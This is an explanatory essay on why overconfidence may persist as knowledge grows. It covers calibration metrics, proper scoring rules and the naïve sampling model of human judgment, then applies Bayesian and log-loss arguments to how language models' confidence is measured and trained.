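# Why more knowledge may not fix overconfidence when inference draws on limited evidence

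## Calibration, overconfidence and the evidence a judgment uses

Overconfidence means being surer than one's accuracy warrants. Psychologists have documented it in people since at least the 1970s, and researchers now also measure it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. A person or model rarely uses everything it has learned to answer a particular question. If overconfidence comes from the limited evidence it does use, learning more may not help much.

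*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) uses the population of Burma as its running example. A person who doesn't know the figure remembers that Burma is in Asia and thinks of four Asian countries whose populations are familiar. One of the four has 25 million people or fewer and three have 60 million or fewer, so the person answers that there is an even chance that Burma's population is between 25 and 60 million. The answer would be the same even if the person could list the populations of thirty Asian countries given an afternoon, because it is based only on the four that came to mind.

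Stored knowledge is everything a judge has learned, and the evidence used is the part of it that enters a particular judgment. The two can differ greatly. In four experiments, Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found that people sometimes guessed a value that questioning showed they knew to be the least likely.

A language model's stored knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model answers. The evidence used includes text supplied with the question, such as a document from a search, and sampled answers when someone runs the same question several times and compares the results. One difference from people is that a person can recall four countries and leave out the rest, while nothing in a network's computation obviously corresponds to that kind of recall. Researchers have to test by experiment whether models behave as if they judged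 from a few cases.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question, which learning can't remove, from uncertainty that more training or better retrieval could reduce. Training adds to what a model knows, while retrieval adds to the evidence it uses for a particular answer. A low confidence score doesn't show whether either would help.

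### Measuring calibration

A judge is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) write in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* that one can accept such a forecaster's predictions "at face value". Calibration is a property of many judgments taken together, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

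Suppose a judge answers ten questions, giving 90% confidence to five answers and 60% to the other five.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |
| 75% (average) | 10 | 6 | 60% | 15 points |

Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers, here 75% minus 60%, or 15 points. Expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by each group's share of the answers: (5/10 × 0.10) + (5/10 × 0.20) = 0.15. The two figures match only because confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups. If all five of the 90% answers had been right, overconfidence would have fallen to 5 points, but expected calibration error would have stayed at 0.15 because it also counts underconfidence as error.

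Real tests use hundreds or thousands of answers, usually sorted into ten groups of equal width. The result depends somewhat on how the researcher draws the groups, and much more on the answer key. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, 100 trivia questions and checked every apparent error by hand. After they corrected the marking and dropped one disputed question, accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet. If a model gives a correct answer with high confidence and the key marks it wrong, it counts as a confident mistake, so marking errors like these make the model look more overconfident than it is.

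For ranges, such as the one for Burma, the corresponding measure is the hit rate, which is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. A calibrated judge's 90% intervals have a hit rate of 90%. Intervals too narrow to reach the stated rate show overprecision.

### Overprecision and its neighbours

Overprecision is easy to confuse with two other kinds of overconfidence. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes the three. A student who gets three questions right on a ten-question quiz but believes she got five shows overestimation. If she thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her, that is overplacement. Overprecision is being too certain that an answer is accurate, whether the question is about her own score or the length of the Nile. In the studies the paper reviews, people's 90% confidence intervals contained the right answer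 less than half the time.

These failings don't necessarily occur together. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants eighteen short quizzes each and asked them to assign a probability to each possible score from 0 to 10. On the hard quizzes, people averaged 0.71 correct answers but believed they had 1.50. On the easy ones, they averaged 8.86 and believed they had 8.64, a slight underestimate. The pattern reverses when people compare themselves with others, as they tend to rank themselves too low on hard tasks and too high on easy ones.

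Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance, and worse information about everyone else's, so their estimates lean towards what they already expected. Someone who expects a middling score and is unsure how a quiz went will guess too high after a hard quiz and too low after an easy one. A sensible reasoner should do roughly the same with a noisy signal, so a judge whose confidence exceeds its accuracy on unusually hard questions may not be reasoning badly. Overprecision is harder to excuse this way. Moore and Healy found it the most persistent of the three kinds of overconfidence, and they concede that their theory does little to predict when it will occur.

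About three quarters of the studies of overestimation measured people's confidence in one answer at a time, for instance on whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Being too sure of a single answer is both overestimation and overprecision, so the data from these studies can't separate the two. Tests that collect a confidence score with each of a language model's answers have the same problem.

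### Why knowledge and calibration are separate

If it rains every other day, a forecaster who knows the pattern can alternate between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain. Another, who knows only that it rains half the time, can forecast 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg make the general point that a forecaster who always gives the base rate, the long-run frequency of the event, is well calibrated but useless.

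Extra knowledge can also narrow a forecast range without changing how often the range contains the truth. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 forecasts of a quantity that varied around a shifting centre. An ideal forecaster knew where the centre was each time, while a second knew only the long-run spread of outcomes. Both passed the standard check of calibration. In that simulation, the ideal forecaster's 90% interval is about 3.3 units wide and the other's about 4.7, and each contains the truth nine times in ten. Gneiting and colleagues call the narrowness of a forecast's intervals its sharpness.

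Accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration. An expert who is right 90% of the time but claims 99% certainty is overconfident. DeepSeek was underconfident when Meyer and colleagues asked it, in a second step, how likely its own answers were to be true. Its estimates averaged 77.6%, while 90.9% of the answers were correct.

A judge can be perfectly or poorly calibrated regardless of how much it knows. As it learns more, it will stay calibrated only if its confidence rises as much as its accuracy, which isn't logically guaranteed.

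### Scores that reward both

Expected calibration error doesn't measure whether a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model can push the error towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known, and Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, call it proper if the forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability.

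The commonest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the judge states *q*. The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. The second term doesn't depend on *q*, so only better information can reduce it. It is largest, at 0.25, when the judge can do no better than a coin toss, and it falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

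If the penalty were the absolute rather than squared difference between forecast and outcome, a judge who is 60% sure would do best by claiming 100%, because the expected penalty falls steadily as the claimed probability rises. Anyone who tried to score well under this rule would learn to be overconfident, so the rule is improper even though it looks as reasonable as the squared one.

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is 2.3 for being wrong at 90% confidence and 4.6 for being wrong at 99%. It has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty for a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1.

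The Brier score for a set of forecasts splits into a calibration part and a part that DeGroot and Fienberg call refinement, which reflects how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. They proved that every proper score for yes-or-no events divides this way, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the result to events with more than two outcomes. The judge in the table above has a Brier score of 0.225, of which 0.025 comes from miscalibration and 0.200 from refinement. A judge who got the same six answers right but attached 60% to all ten would have no calibration error but a worse Brier score, 0.240, because the forecasts would not separate the better answers from the worse. If the overconfident judge said 80% and 40% instead of 90% and 60%, the score would improve to 0.200.

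When researchers care only about that separation, they often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Adding the same amount to every confidence score does not change AUROC, so a model can have an excellent AUROC and still be badly overconfident.

### Reading a model's confidence

With people, researchers mostly ask. A language model offers at least three readings, and they often disagree.

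Token probability comes from inside the model. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For multiple-choice questions, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, rescaled the probabilities of the letters A to D to add up to one. For longer answers, researchers commonly take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because of their length.

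Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how confident it is, either with its answer or in a later step that takes the answer as fixed. Sample agreement is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer, so if seven of ten runs agree, the confidence is 0.7. This measures how consistently the model gives an answer, which isn't quite the same as how likely the answer is to be true. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each question, and all three repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

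Studies disagree about which measure of a model's confidence is best calibrated. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probability was best calibrated, followed by agreement over ten samples, verbal hedges such as "probably", and finally stated percentages. Meyer and colleagues found nearly the reverse on short free answers. In both models they tested, the percentage stated along with the answer had a lower calibration error than sample agreement and separated right answers from wrong ones far better. Both results are limited evidence. Multiple-choice letters are the easiest case for token probability, and its advantage over verbal hedges disappeared when Terranova and colleagues removed the options. Meyer and colleagues' trivia test included only seventeen errors in total.

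Some of the conflict comes from how confidence is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring its token probability. They tested five models on four question sets, giving twenty combinations. When the answer followed a bare question, the average token probability was 0.149, and it was below accuracy in eighteen combinations. When the answer followed the prompt that had originally produced it, the average was 0.732, and it was above accuracy in all twenty. The same answers looked underconfident by the first procedure and overconfident by the second, so a claim that a model is overconfident means little without specifying which confidence measure was used and how the researchers took it.

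### Three explanations

There are three main views of where overconfidence comes from, with different implications for whether more knowledge will cure it. On the small-sample view, which Hansson and colleagues developed for people as the "naïve sampling model", a judge treats the few cases it retrieves as if they were representative of the whole population, so extra stored knowledge helps only when the judge draws on more of it. On the learned-uncertainty view, training on a suitable objective, such as a proper scoring rule, teaches a judge how unsure to be with any amount of evidence, including very little. On the reporting view, overconfidence arises when a judge puts its confidence into words or numbers, because listeners prefer precise or bold answers and tests reward them. A judge could then know a great deal, have a fair internal sense of its own ignorance, and still overstate its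 case.

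## The small-sample view: overconfidence from a handful of remembered cases

On the small-sample view, overconfident people may be describing their evidence accurately. They are naïve only in ignoring how few cases they have recalled. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson, psychologists working in Sweden, presented the naïve sampling model in the 2003 paper with the Burma example and set it out at length in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007).

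### From a cue to an answer

The model applies when someone has to estimate a number and can't simply remember it. It has four steps:

1. The judge recalls a fact about the target, called a cue. Burma is in Asia.
2. The cue picks out a reference class, here the other countries of Asia.
3. The judge recalls *n* members of that class whose values are known.
4. The judge reads the answer off those *n* values as though they were the whole class.

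Suppose the four countries that come to mind have 25, 40, 60 and 130 million people. The judge's even-odds range is 25 to 60 million, as before. Asked for a range certain to contain Burma's population, the judge says 25 to 130 million. Asked instead how likely Burma is to have between 30 and 70 million people, the judge finds two of the four countries in that range and says 50%. Hansson and colleagues call the task interval production when the judge supplies the range, and interval assessment when someone else does.

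The researchers have changed their account of what determines *n*. In 2003, Hansson and colleagues treated *n* as a reflection of how much a person knows. Experts would presumably recall more cases, which fitted the observation that they are often better calibrated. A year later, in *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2004) suggested that working memory, the small amount a person can keep in mind at once, limits *n*. In *Naïve Point Estimation*, Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) set *n* at four because short-term memory is estimated to hold about four items, give or take two. Learning should gradually reduce overconfidence if *n* rises with knowledge, but if memory keeps *n* near four, a person can learn for years and stay just as overconfident.

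### Where the misses come from

Even a perfect 50% interval misses the true value half the time. The judge expects those misses, because some of the recalled cases lie outside the interval. Hansson and colleagues list three further sources of error that don't show up in the sample.

One assumption is that the target is never among the recalled cases, since otherwise there would be nothing to estimate. This has little effect when the class is large but matters more when it is small.

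A small sample also understates how much the population varies. The judge sees how far the cases fall from their own mean, which is always closer to them overall than the population's true mean is. Statisticians compensate by multiplying the sample's variance, the average squared distance from its mean, by *n*/(*n* − 1), or 4/3 for four cases. The naïve judge doesn't make this correction, and Hansson and colleagues calculate that a 50% interval drawn from four cases then covers only 39% of a normally distributed population, even if it is centred correctly.

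A sample of four cases usually isn't representative of the population. By chance, the cases may all be on the large side or all on the small side, which shifts the interval. When the simulation included this sampling error, average coverage fell to 34%, so a judge who describes four cases accurately and claims a 50% chance of being right is right about a third of the time.

The 39% is slightly too low because it comes from applying the factor of 4/3 to the width of the interval. The standard correction, which Lindskog and colleagues use, applies the factor to the variance and so changes the width only by the square root of 4/3. On that basis, a well-centred interval covers 44% of values, and coverage drops to about 36% when both the centre and the width vary from sample to sample, so the shortfall is still large.

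### Why the size of the store drops out

The widest range this judge can give runs from the smallest recalled case to the largest. To find its hit rate, line up the target and the *n* recalled cases in order of size. If nothing sets the target apart from the cases, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the line. Statisticians call such values exchangeable. The range misses the target only when the target comes first or last, which happens with probability 2/(*n* + 1), so the hit rate is

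1 − 2/(*n* + 1) = (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

The hit rate is 50% with three cases, 60% with four and 75% with seven, but the judge believes it is 100%. This holds for a distribution of any shape, as long as ties are rare. The hit rate doesn't depend on the number of cases in long-term memory. Someone who knows the population of every other country in Asia but thinks of only four has the same 60% hit rate as someone who knows only four, provided that both sets of four are a fair draw.

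The formula also shows why leaving the target out matters in a small class. On a continent of thirteen countries, a judge who recalled all twelve others would still give a range that contained the thirteenth only 11 times in 13, or 85% of the time.

Knowing more can still make the range sharper. Someone who knows South-East Asia well may compare Burma with four of its neighbours instead of with four countries from anywhere in Asia. If populations vary half as much within the closer group, the range will be about half as wide and will sit nearer to the truth. But Burma's population is still one of five exchangeable values, so it will be the lowest or highest two times in five, and the hit rate will stay at 60%.

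Lindskog and colleagues compare estimating an average from everything a person has stored with estimating it from a few recalled values. If people used all *N* stored values, their estimate would typically miss the population average by σ/√*N*, where σ is the population standard deviation. For a thousand values, that is about 3% of σ. An average of four recalled values typically misses by σ/2, however many more are stored.

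The weak point in the derivation is the assumption that the target is exchangeable with the recalled cases. Cases that come easily to mind may be large and newsworthy, while the target may be obscure. Such a target will fall outside the range of the recalled cases more often than the formula allows. People seem to sense this problem. When Lindskog and colleagues taught students the revenues of invented companies, on a scale from 1 to 1,000, the students' guesses averaged 482 for companies they had studied and 410 for companies they had never seen. They apparently took an unfamiliar name as a sign of a small company. This inference was worthless in the experiment because names and revenues had been paired at random, but it might often help outside the laboratory.

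### A 90% interval from four cases

A judge who assumes that values follow the normal, bell-shaped curve can give an interval that extends beyond the most extreme remembered case, which reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose someone remembers noon temperatures of 18, 20, 23 and 27 degrees on four midsummer days and wants a 90% interval for another such day. The mean is 22, and the squared distances from it add up to 46. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives the sample's own standard deviation, 3.4 degrees. Dividing by three instead gives the corrected standard deviation, 3.9. In a normal population, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The naïve judge applies this to the sample's own standard deviation, which gives a margin of 5.6 degrees and an interval of 16.4 to 27.6. That margin is 1.42 corrected standard deviations.

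The hit rate of such intervals depends on how far a new temperature tends to fall from the mean of the four old ones. A new day's temperature varies around the true mean with variance σ², and the mean of four days varies around it with variance σ²/4, so the difference between them has variance 1.25σ². The judge also has to estimate σ from the same four days. Student's *t* distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, accounts for the error in that estimate, and with four cases it has three degrees of freedom. The naïve interval extends 1.42 corrected standard deviations either side of the mean, which is 1.42/√1.25 = 1.27 on the *t* scale, and 71% of the distribution lies within that distance. To contain 90%, the interval has to extend 2.35 on that scale, or 2.35 × √1.25 = 2.63 corrected standard deviations. For those four days, the calibrated interval is 11.7 to 32.3 degrees.

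The same calculation for other sample sizes gives the following figures, with half-widths in corrected standard deviations.

| Cases recalled | Hit rate of the full range | Hit rate of the naïve 90% interval | Naïve half-width | Half-width needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 64% | 1.34 | 3.37 |
| 4 | 60% | 71% | 1.42 | 2.63 |
| 7 | 75% | 80% | 1.52 | 2.08 |
| 30 | 94% | 88% | 1.62 | 1.73 |

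With thirty cases the naïve judge is almost calibrated, so the problem really is confined to small numbers.

People often do worse than any row of the table. Hansson and colleagues report that 100% intervals often contain the truth only about 40% of the time, less often than the range of three fairly drawn cases would. People may recall fewer than three cases, or cases that match the target poorly. Something besides small samples may also be narrowing their ranges.

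### Producing a range and judging one

More surprisingly, the model implies that a person should be far less overconfident when judging a range than when producing one, even with the same knowledge and the same small memory.

The share of a small sample that falls inside a fixed range is right on average. If half the countries of Asia fall within some range, a judge who thinks of four may find anywhere from none to all of them inside it, so answers will vary from 0% to 100% but average 50%. The spread of a small sample, however, is too small on average, so the errors don't cancel when judges produce the range themselves.

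If a second judge, who recalls four different countries, assesses the first judge's 100% range, each of those countries has a 60% chance of lying inside it, just as the target does. The second judge's answers will therefore average 60%, which equals the hit rate of the ranges the first judge was certain about.

The second judge has to think of different countries, because any country that both judges recall automatically lies inside the range. If they recall the same four, the second judge will also say 100%. If they have one in common, the second judge's answers will average (1 + 3 × 0.6)/4 = 70%, which is ten points too high.

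Hansson and colleagues checked these predictions by simulation, using the populations of 188 countries from a United Nations database. In each round the computer picked a target country, drew between three and seven others from the same continent, and used them to produce 50%, 75% and 100% intervals. It then drew a fresh sample of the same size to judge each interval. Over two million rounds, the produced intervals were badly overconfident, most of all when the samples were small. The judged probabilities stayed close to the true hit rates, though they were moderately too high for the 100% intervals because the fresh sample could include countries from the first but never the target.

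The researchers then gave the task to forty undergraduates. Twenty of them each produced 120 intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, forty at each of three confidence levels. Each of the other twenty received one producer's intervals and estimated the probability that each interval contained the country's true population. Nobody received feedback. The judges' overconfidence averaged about 10 points, significantly less than the producers'. Afterwards the judges produced their own intervals for the same countries, and their overconfidence rose to a level that didn't differ significantly from the producers'. The judges' lower overconfidence in the first task therefore can't be explained by their being more knowledgeable or more cautious than the producers.

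The model predicted an average close to zero, so the 10 points count slightly against it. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because different students recalled some of the same countries. The arithmetic above shows that for the widest ranges, one shared country in four would be enough. But the students didn't report which countries they had in mind, so the suggestion is untested.

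Two later experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) found the same contrast, with overconfidence almost disappearing when participants evaluated the intervals instead of producing them. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* describes a related method, in which people see the entire range of possible values divided into intervals and estimate the likelihood of each. This significantly reduced overprecision in three experiments. The paper's explanation, that the method forces people to consider every possible outcome, is compatible with the naïve sampling model but doesn't depend on it.

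Judges can have low average overconfidence and still be poorly calibrated. A judge who recalls four cases claims too much by answering 100% when all four fall inside a range, and too little by answering 0% when none do. These errors cancel only in the average. Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell, in *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches*, describe a more careful reasoner, who starts by treating every proportion as equally likely. This reasoner adds one to the number of cases inside the range and two to the total number of cases before dividing, so four out of four becomes 5/6, or 83%.

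The reporting view can explain the contrast between the two tasks without any assumption about memory. People who produce a range can choose to make it narrow, perhaps because a narrow answer sounds more informative, while people who judge a given range can't change its width. The contrast is therefore not decisive evidence for the small-sample view either.

### Guesses where the values are rare

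Evidence that doesn't involve ranges is therefore helpful. In the first experiment in *Naïve Point Estimation*, thirty students learned the revenues of sixty invented companies. For one group, the revenues were bunched at the top and bottom of the scale, with about 7% in the middle fifth. When asked how many companies fell into each of ten bands, most of this group correctly reproduced the two peaks. Yet when they guessed the revenue of a company they had never seen, 27% of their guesses fell in that middle fifth.

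The naïve sampling model accounts for both answers. Counting how many recalled cases fall into a band gives the right share on average. Averaging four recalled cases to guess a single value often gives a number in the empty middle, because the four usually include both high and low values. With *n* set at four, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the distribution of the students' answers, compared with 0.86 for a version that used every stored value.

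In a third experiment, Lindskog and colleagues tested whether people guess in the middle to avoid being badly wrong. They offered some participants a bonus only for guesses within 100 units of the truth, which makes guessing near a peak the better policy. The bonus made no significant difference. Training people to sort the companies into five size categories, from small to large, did help. People trained this way gave 15% of their answers in the middle category, compared with 24% for people trained to give exact numbers. The categories presumably made the two peaks easier to notice, which would be consistent with the model.

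None of these experiments interfered with short-term memory, so they don't show directly that its capacity sets the sample size. After seeing the first results, the researchers also added the rule that unfamiliar companies are small, and the model didn't fit without it. In *Man as a naïve intuitive statistician*, the final report on a 2007–2012 research project, Juslin nevertheless concludes from this line of work that people don't spontaneously store a summary of a distribution, except perhaps its average. Instead, he argues, they work one out from remembered examples when they need it to answer a question.

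### Samples that people do not question

So far the recalled cases have been few but unbiased. Klaus Fiedler, a psychologist at Heidelberg University, argues more broadly in *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000) that the samples people get from the world or from memory tend to be skewed towards what is close, striking or already the focus of attention, and that people lack the ability to understand and correct for this. He calls this failure metacognitive myopia, a short-sightedness in checking one's own thinking. According to *Metacognitive Myopia*, people are often "remarkably sensitive" even to complex samples, but they take the validity of the information for granted.

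On this account, people can reason soundly and still reach a biased conclusion. Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell give the example of people who rate murder as more common than suicide. Newspapers report murders more often, so even someone who recalled every report equally well would get the ranking wrong. The usual explanation is instead that murders come to mind more easily.

The way researchers collect a sample can make it useless for answering a question. Suppose 10% of people with HIV and 1% of people without it are addicted to drugs. A study that recruits a thousand people from each group will find 100 addicts with HIV and 10 without, so 91% of the addicts in the study have HIV. In a population where one person in a thousand has HIV, only about 1% of addicts have it. Fiedler, Ackerman and Scarampi, in *Metacognition*, report that people use samples like this, in which half the members have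 HIV, to estimate risks in the population.

Telling people that a sample is biased doesn't do much to stop it from influencing them. In the experiments in *Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice*, participants estimated health risks after reading how experts had drawn their samples. The advice strongly affected their estimates whether the sample was valid or seriously biased, even when participants thought the advice was invalid, and even after a full explanation of what was wrong with it.

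Repetition can also distort judgment. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, had people listen to descriptions of four applicants for a room in a shared flat. The best applicant had six good qualities and two bad ones, while a weaker one had three of each. The recording repeated some items, so listeners heard seven good points and three bad ones for the weaker applicant, against six and four for the best. The repetitions biased ratings even when people were explicitly warned to ignore them. In a later experiment, a blunter explanation produced only superficial corrections. The researchers think people can't deliberately stop themselves from learning from something they have heard twice. Six remembered facts may therefore include only three distinct ones, with the rest being repetitions.

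Fiedler, Ackerman and Scarampi offer a tentative explanation for why people fail to discount evidence that they know to be bad. Most real situations don't give people enough information to correct a biased sample properly, so they may have learned not to try, and then carry the habit over to cases where correcting would be easy.

People do take some account of the amount of evidence, though. Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell describe a study in which participants judged how likeable someone was from randomly drawn traits. Participants made more extreme judgments after seeing more traits, as they should if they start from a neutral expectation. A strictly naïve judge would have been just as extreme, on average, after a few traits as after many. In other tasks, people notice sample size but misuse it. In the experiments in *Metacognitive myopia in change detection*, participants judged whether a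 proportion had gone up or down between two samples, and they readily detected an increase only when the second sample was also larger.

Fiedler's problem also differs in that collecting more cases the same way doesn't fix it. As the number of fairly drawn cases grows, a naïve judge's 90% intervals approach a 90% hit rate. But if the HIV study recruited ten times as many people in the same way, it would still find that 91% of addicts had the disease, and a judge who noticed the larger sample would have reason to feel even surer.

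### When knowledge grows and the number of cases does not

If short-term memory fixes *n* at about four, the model predicts that a person who keeps learning will improve in one way, by remembering more exact answers. For those questions, the person has no estimate to be overconfident about.

Remembering exact answers can make people's calibration look better than it is. Suppose someone remembers the exact answer to 20% of the questions on a test. For the rest, they give intervals based on four cases, with 100% confidence, and 60% of these intervals contain the right answer. The overall hit rate is 20% + 80% × 0.6 = 68%. If study raises the remembered share to 60%, the hit rate rises to 84%, and measured overconfidence falls from 32 points to 16. On the questions that still require an estimate, overconfidence stays at 40 points. A test of whether knowledge improves calibration therefore has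 to separate the answers people remember from those they work out.

When people estimate an answer rather than recall it, closer comparison cases should make their intervals narrower and the midpoints more accurate without changing the hit rate. New knowledge that doesn't supply closer cases shouldn't even make their guesses more consistent from one occasion to the next. Both beginners and experts should show little average overconfidence when they judge ranges that someone else supplies. It would count against the view if experience raised the hit rate on estimated answers while the number of cases recalled stayed the same. Experiments on training and expertise are directly relevant here.

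Such a result is possible, because the model assumes that people don't correct for small samples but doesn't show that they can't learn to. In the temperature example, the calibrated interval is 1.85 times as wide as the naïve one. A person who only ever recalled four cases, but who had learned from enough misses to widen every 90% range by that factor, would be calibrated for normally distributed quantities.

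## The learned-uncertainty view: good training makes confidence fit the evidence

On the learned-uncertainty view, a small sample causes overconfidence only when the judge uses it uncorrected, and suitable training can teach the correction.

### Calibration with four cases, or none

The argument comes from Bayesian statistics, in which a judge starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about what is likely before seeing any cases, and revises it as cases arrive. If the prior matches the environment, events the judge considers 10% likely beforehand happen 10% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of an event in light of the cases seen, so across all the occasions on which the judge puts the chance of an event at 80%, the event happens 80% of the time. This holds however few cases the judge has seen. With none, the judge states the base rate, which is calibrated but uninformative.

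For example, suppose a judge assesses whether a country's population lies in a given range, and that over many such questions, the share of countries inside the range is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The judge recalls a random sample of four countries. The Bayesian probability that the country in question is inside the range is the number of recalled countries inside it plus one, divided by the total number recalled plus two.

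| Recalled countries inside the range | Raw frequency | Bayesian answer | How often the target is inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 83% | 83% |

The five rows are equally common, so the raw frequencies have an expected calibration error of 10 points, while the Bayesian answers have none. A judge who recalls no countries is right to say 50%.

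A Bayesian with the right prior also knows how large its errors tend to be. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the general result that if the data come from the prior, the average variance of the judge's beliefs equals the average squared error of the judge's estimates. In the example, someone who estimates the share of countries inside the range without recalling any expects a typical error of 29 percentage points, which matches the actual typical error. With four cases, both figures fall to 17 points.

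### Facts and knowledge of variation

The judge who remembered midsummer temperatures of 18, 20, 23 and 27 degrees needed an interval as wide as 11.7 to 32.3 degrees for a 90% hit rate, largely because the judge had to estimate how much temperatures vary from four days. Suppose the judge already knows, from years of living in the place, that midsummer temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ = 4 degrees.

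Only the average is then uncertain. The gap between a new day and the mean of the four still has variance 1.25σ², so the 90% interval extends

1.645 × √1.25 × σ = 1.84σ

either side of the sample mean. That is 7.4 degrees here, giving a range of 14.6 to 29.4. The hit rate is exactly 90%, with only four remembered days.

Most of the naïve judge's overconfidence came from not knowing the spread. An interval based on the sample's own standard deviation had a hit rate of 71%. If the judge uses the true σ but ignores the uncertainty in the four-day mean, the interval extends 1.645σ on either side of that mean and the hit rate is 86%. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the hit rate to 90%.

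So "more knowledge" can mean two things with different effects. Someone who memorises more individual temperatures but still thinks of only four when asked stays at 71%, whereas learning how much temperatures vary can get them to 90% even if they recall no extra days. People can keep this second kind of knowledge after forgetting nearly all the days they learned it from.

Anyone who had memorised a thousand temperatures could calculate their spread, σ. But if Juslin is right, people mostly don't do this in advance, and instead rebuild the spread each time from whatever comes to mind. A neural network may differ, because training adjusts the same weights over a vast number of examples. The weights can come to reflect how much things vary even if the network can't reproduce the examples.

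### People who correct their mental samples

People may already make a correction of this kind when they judge probabilities. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, give the example of someone at a village fair who wonders how likely a throw is to knock a coconut off its stick. The person remembers or imagines some throws. If there is only one and it succeeds, the raw frequency is 100%, which is an absurd thing to conclude from one throw. In their model, people combine the count with a generic prior:

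estimate = (*S* + β)/(*N* + 2β).

*N* is the number of mental samples, *S* is the number in which the event happens, and β sets the strength of the prior. With β = 1, a single sample in which the event happens gives an estimate of two thirds. With β = 0, the formula gives the raw frequency, so the naïve judge is equivalent to a Bayesian with a strange prior, in which every event is either certain or impossible.

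Zhu and colleagues estimated a realistic β from how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" occur in a large collection of British English, and what probabilities people attach to them. The best fit was β = 0.27. With that prior, four successes in four would justify 94% rather than 83%, so the right correction depends a good deal on the environment.

The model explains why people tend to avoid extreme probabilities. With four samples and β = 1, an event whose underlying probability is 5% gets an average estimate of 20%, and one at 95% gets 80%. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* also reports that people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, though it claims only that the Bayesian sampler is sufficient to explain the data. A rival explanation is that people sometimes misremember a hit as a miss or a miss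 as a hit, which also pulls estimates towards 50%. Average estimates for single events can't distinguish the two models. Their predictions differ for conditional probabilities, such as the chance that an icy day is also frosty, and the Bayesian sampler fitted the average judgments of these better in two experiments. Which model better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on how many mental samples the researchers assumed.

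This only partly supports the learned-uncertainty view. Pulling a proportion towards 50% does not widen a range, and Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, acknowledge that the intervals people produce are typically far too narrow. The sampler also does not fully match how people judge a given range. If the range contains the truth 60% of the time, a Bayesian sampler with four fresh cases and β = 1 would estimate 57% on average, which is slightly underconfident, but Hansson and colleagues' students, who judged ranges that others had produced, were about 10 points overconfident.

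### What the logarithmic penalty teaches

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, uses a proper scoring rule. The model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and the penalty for each prediction is its logarithmic score, usually called log loss in this setting.

In the task in the table above, after four countries in a row have fallen inside the range, the next one does so five times in six. A model that predicts 83% receives an average penalty of 0.45. Predicting 99% raises the average to 0.78, and predicting 100% leads to an infinite penalty the first time a country falls outside the range. Training on many such sequences therefore strongly pushes a model to stop treating four cases as the whole population.

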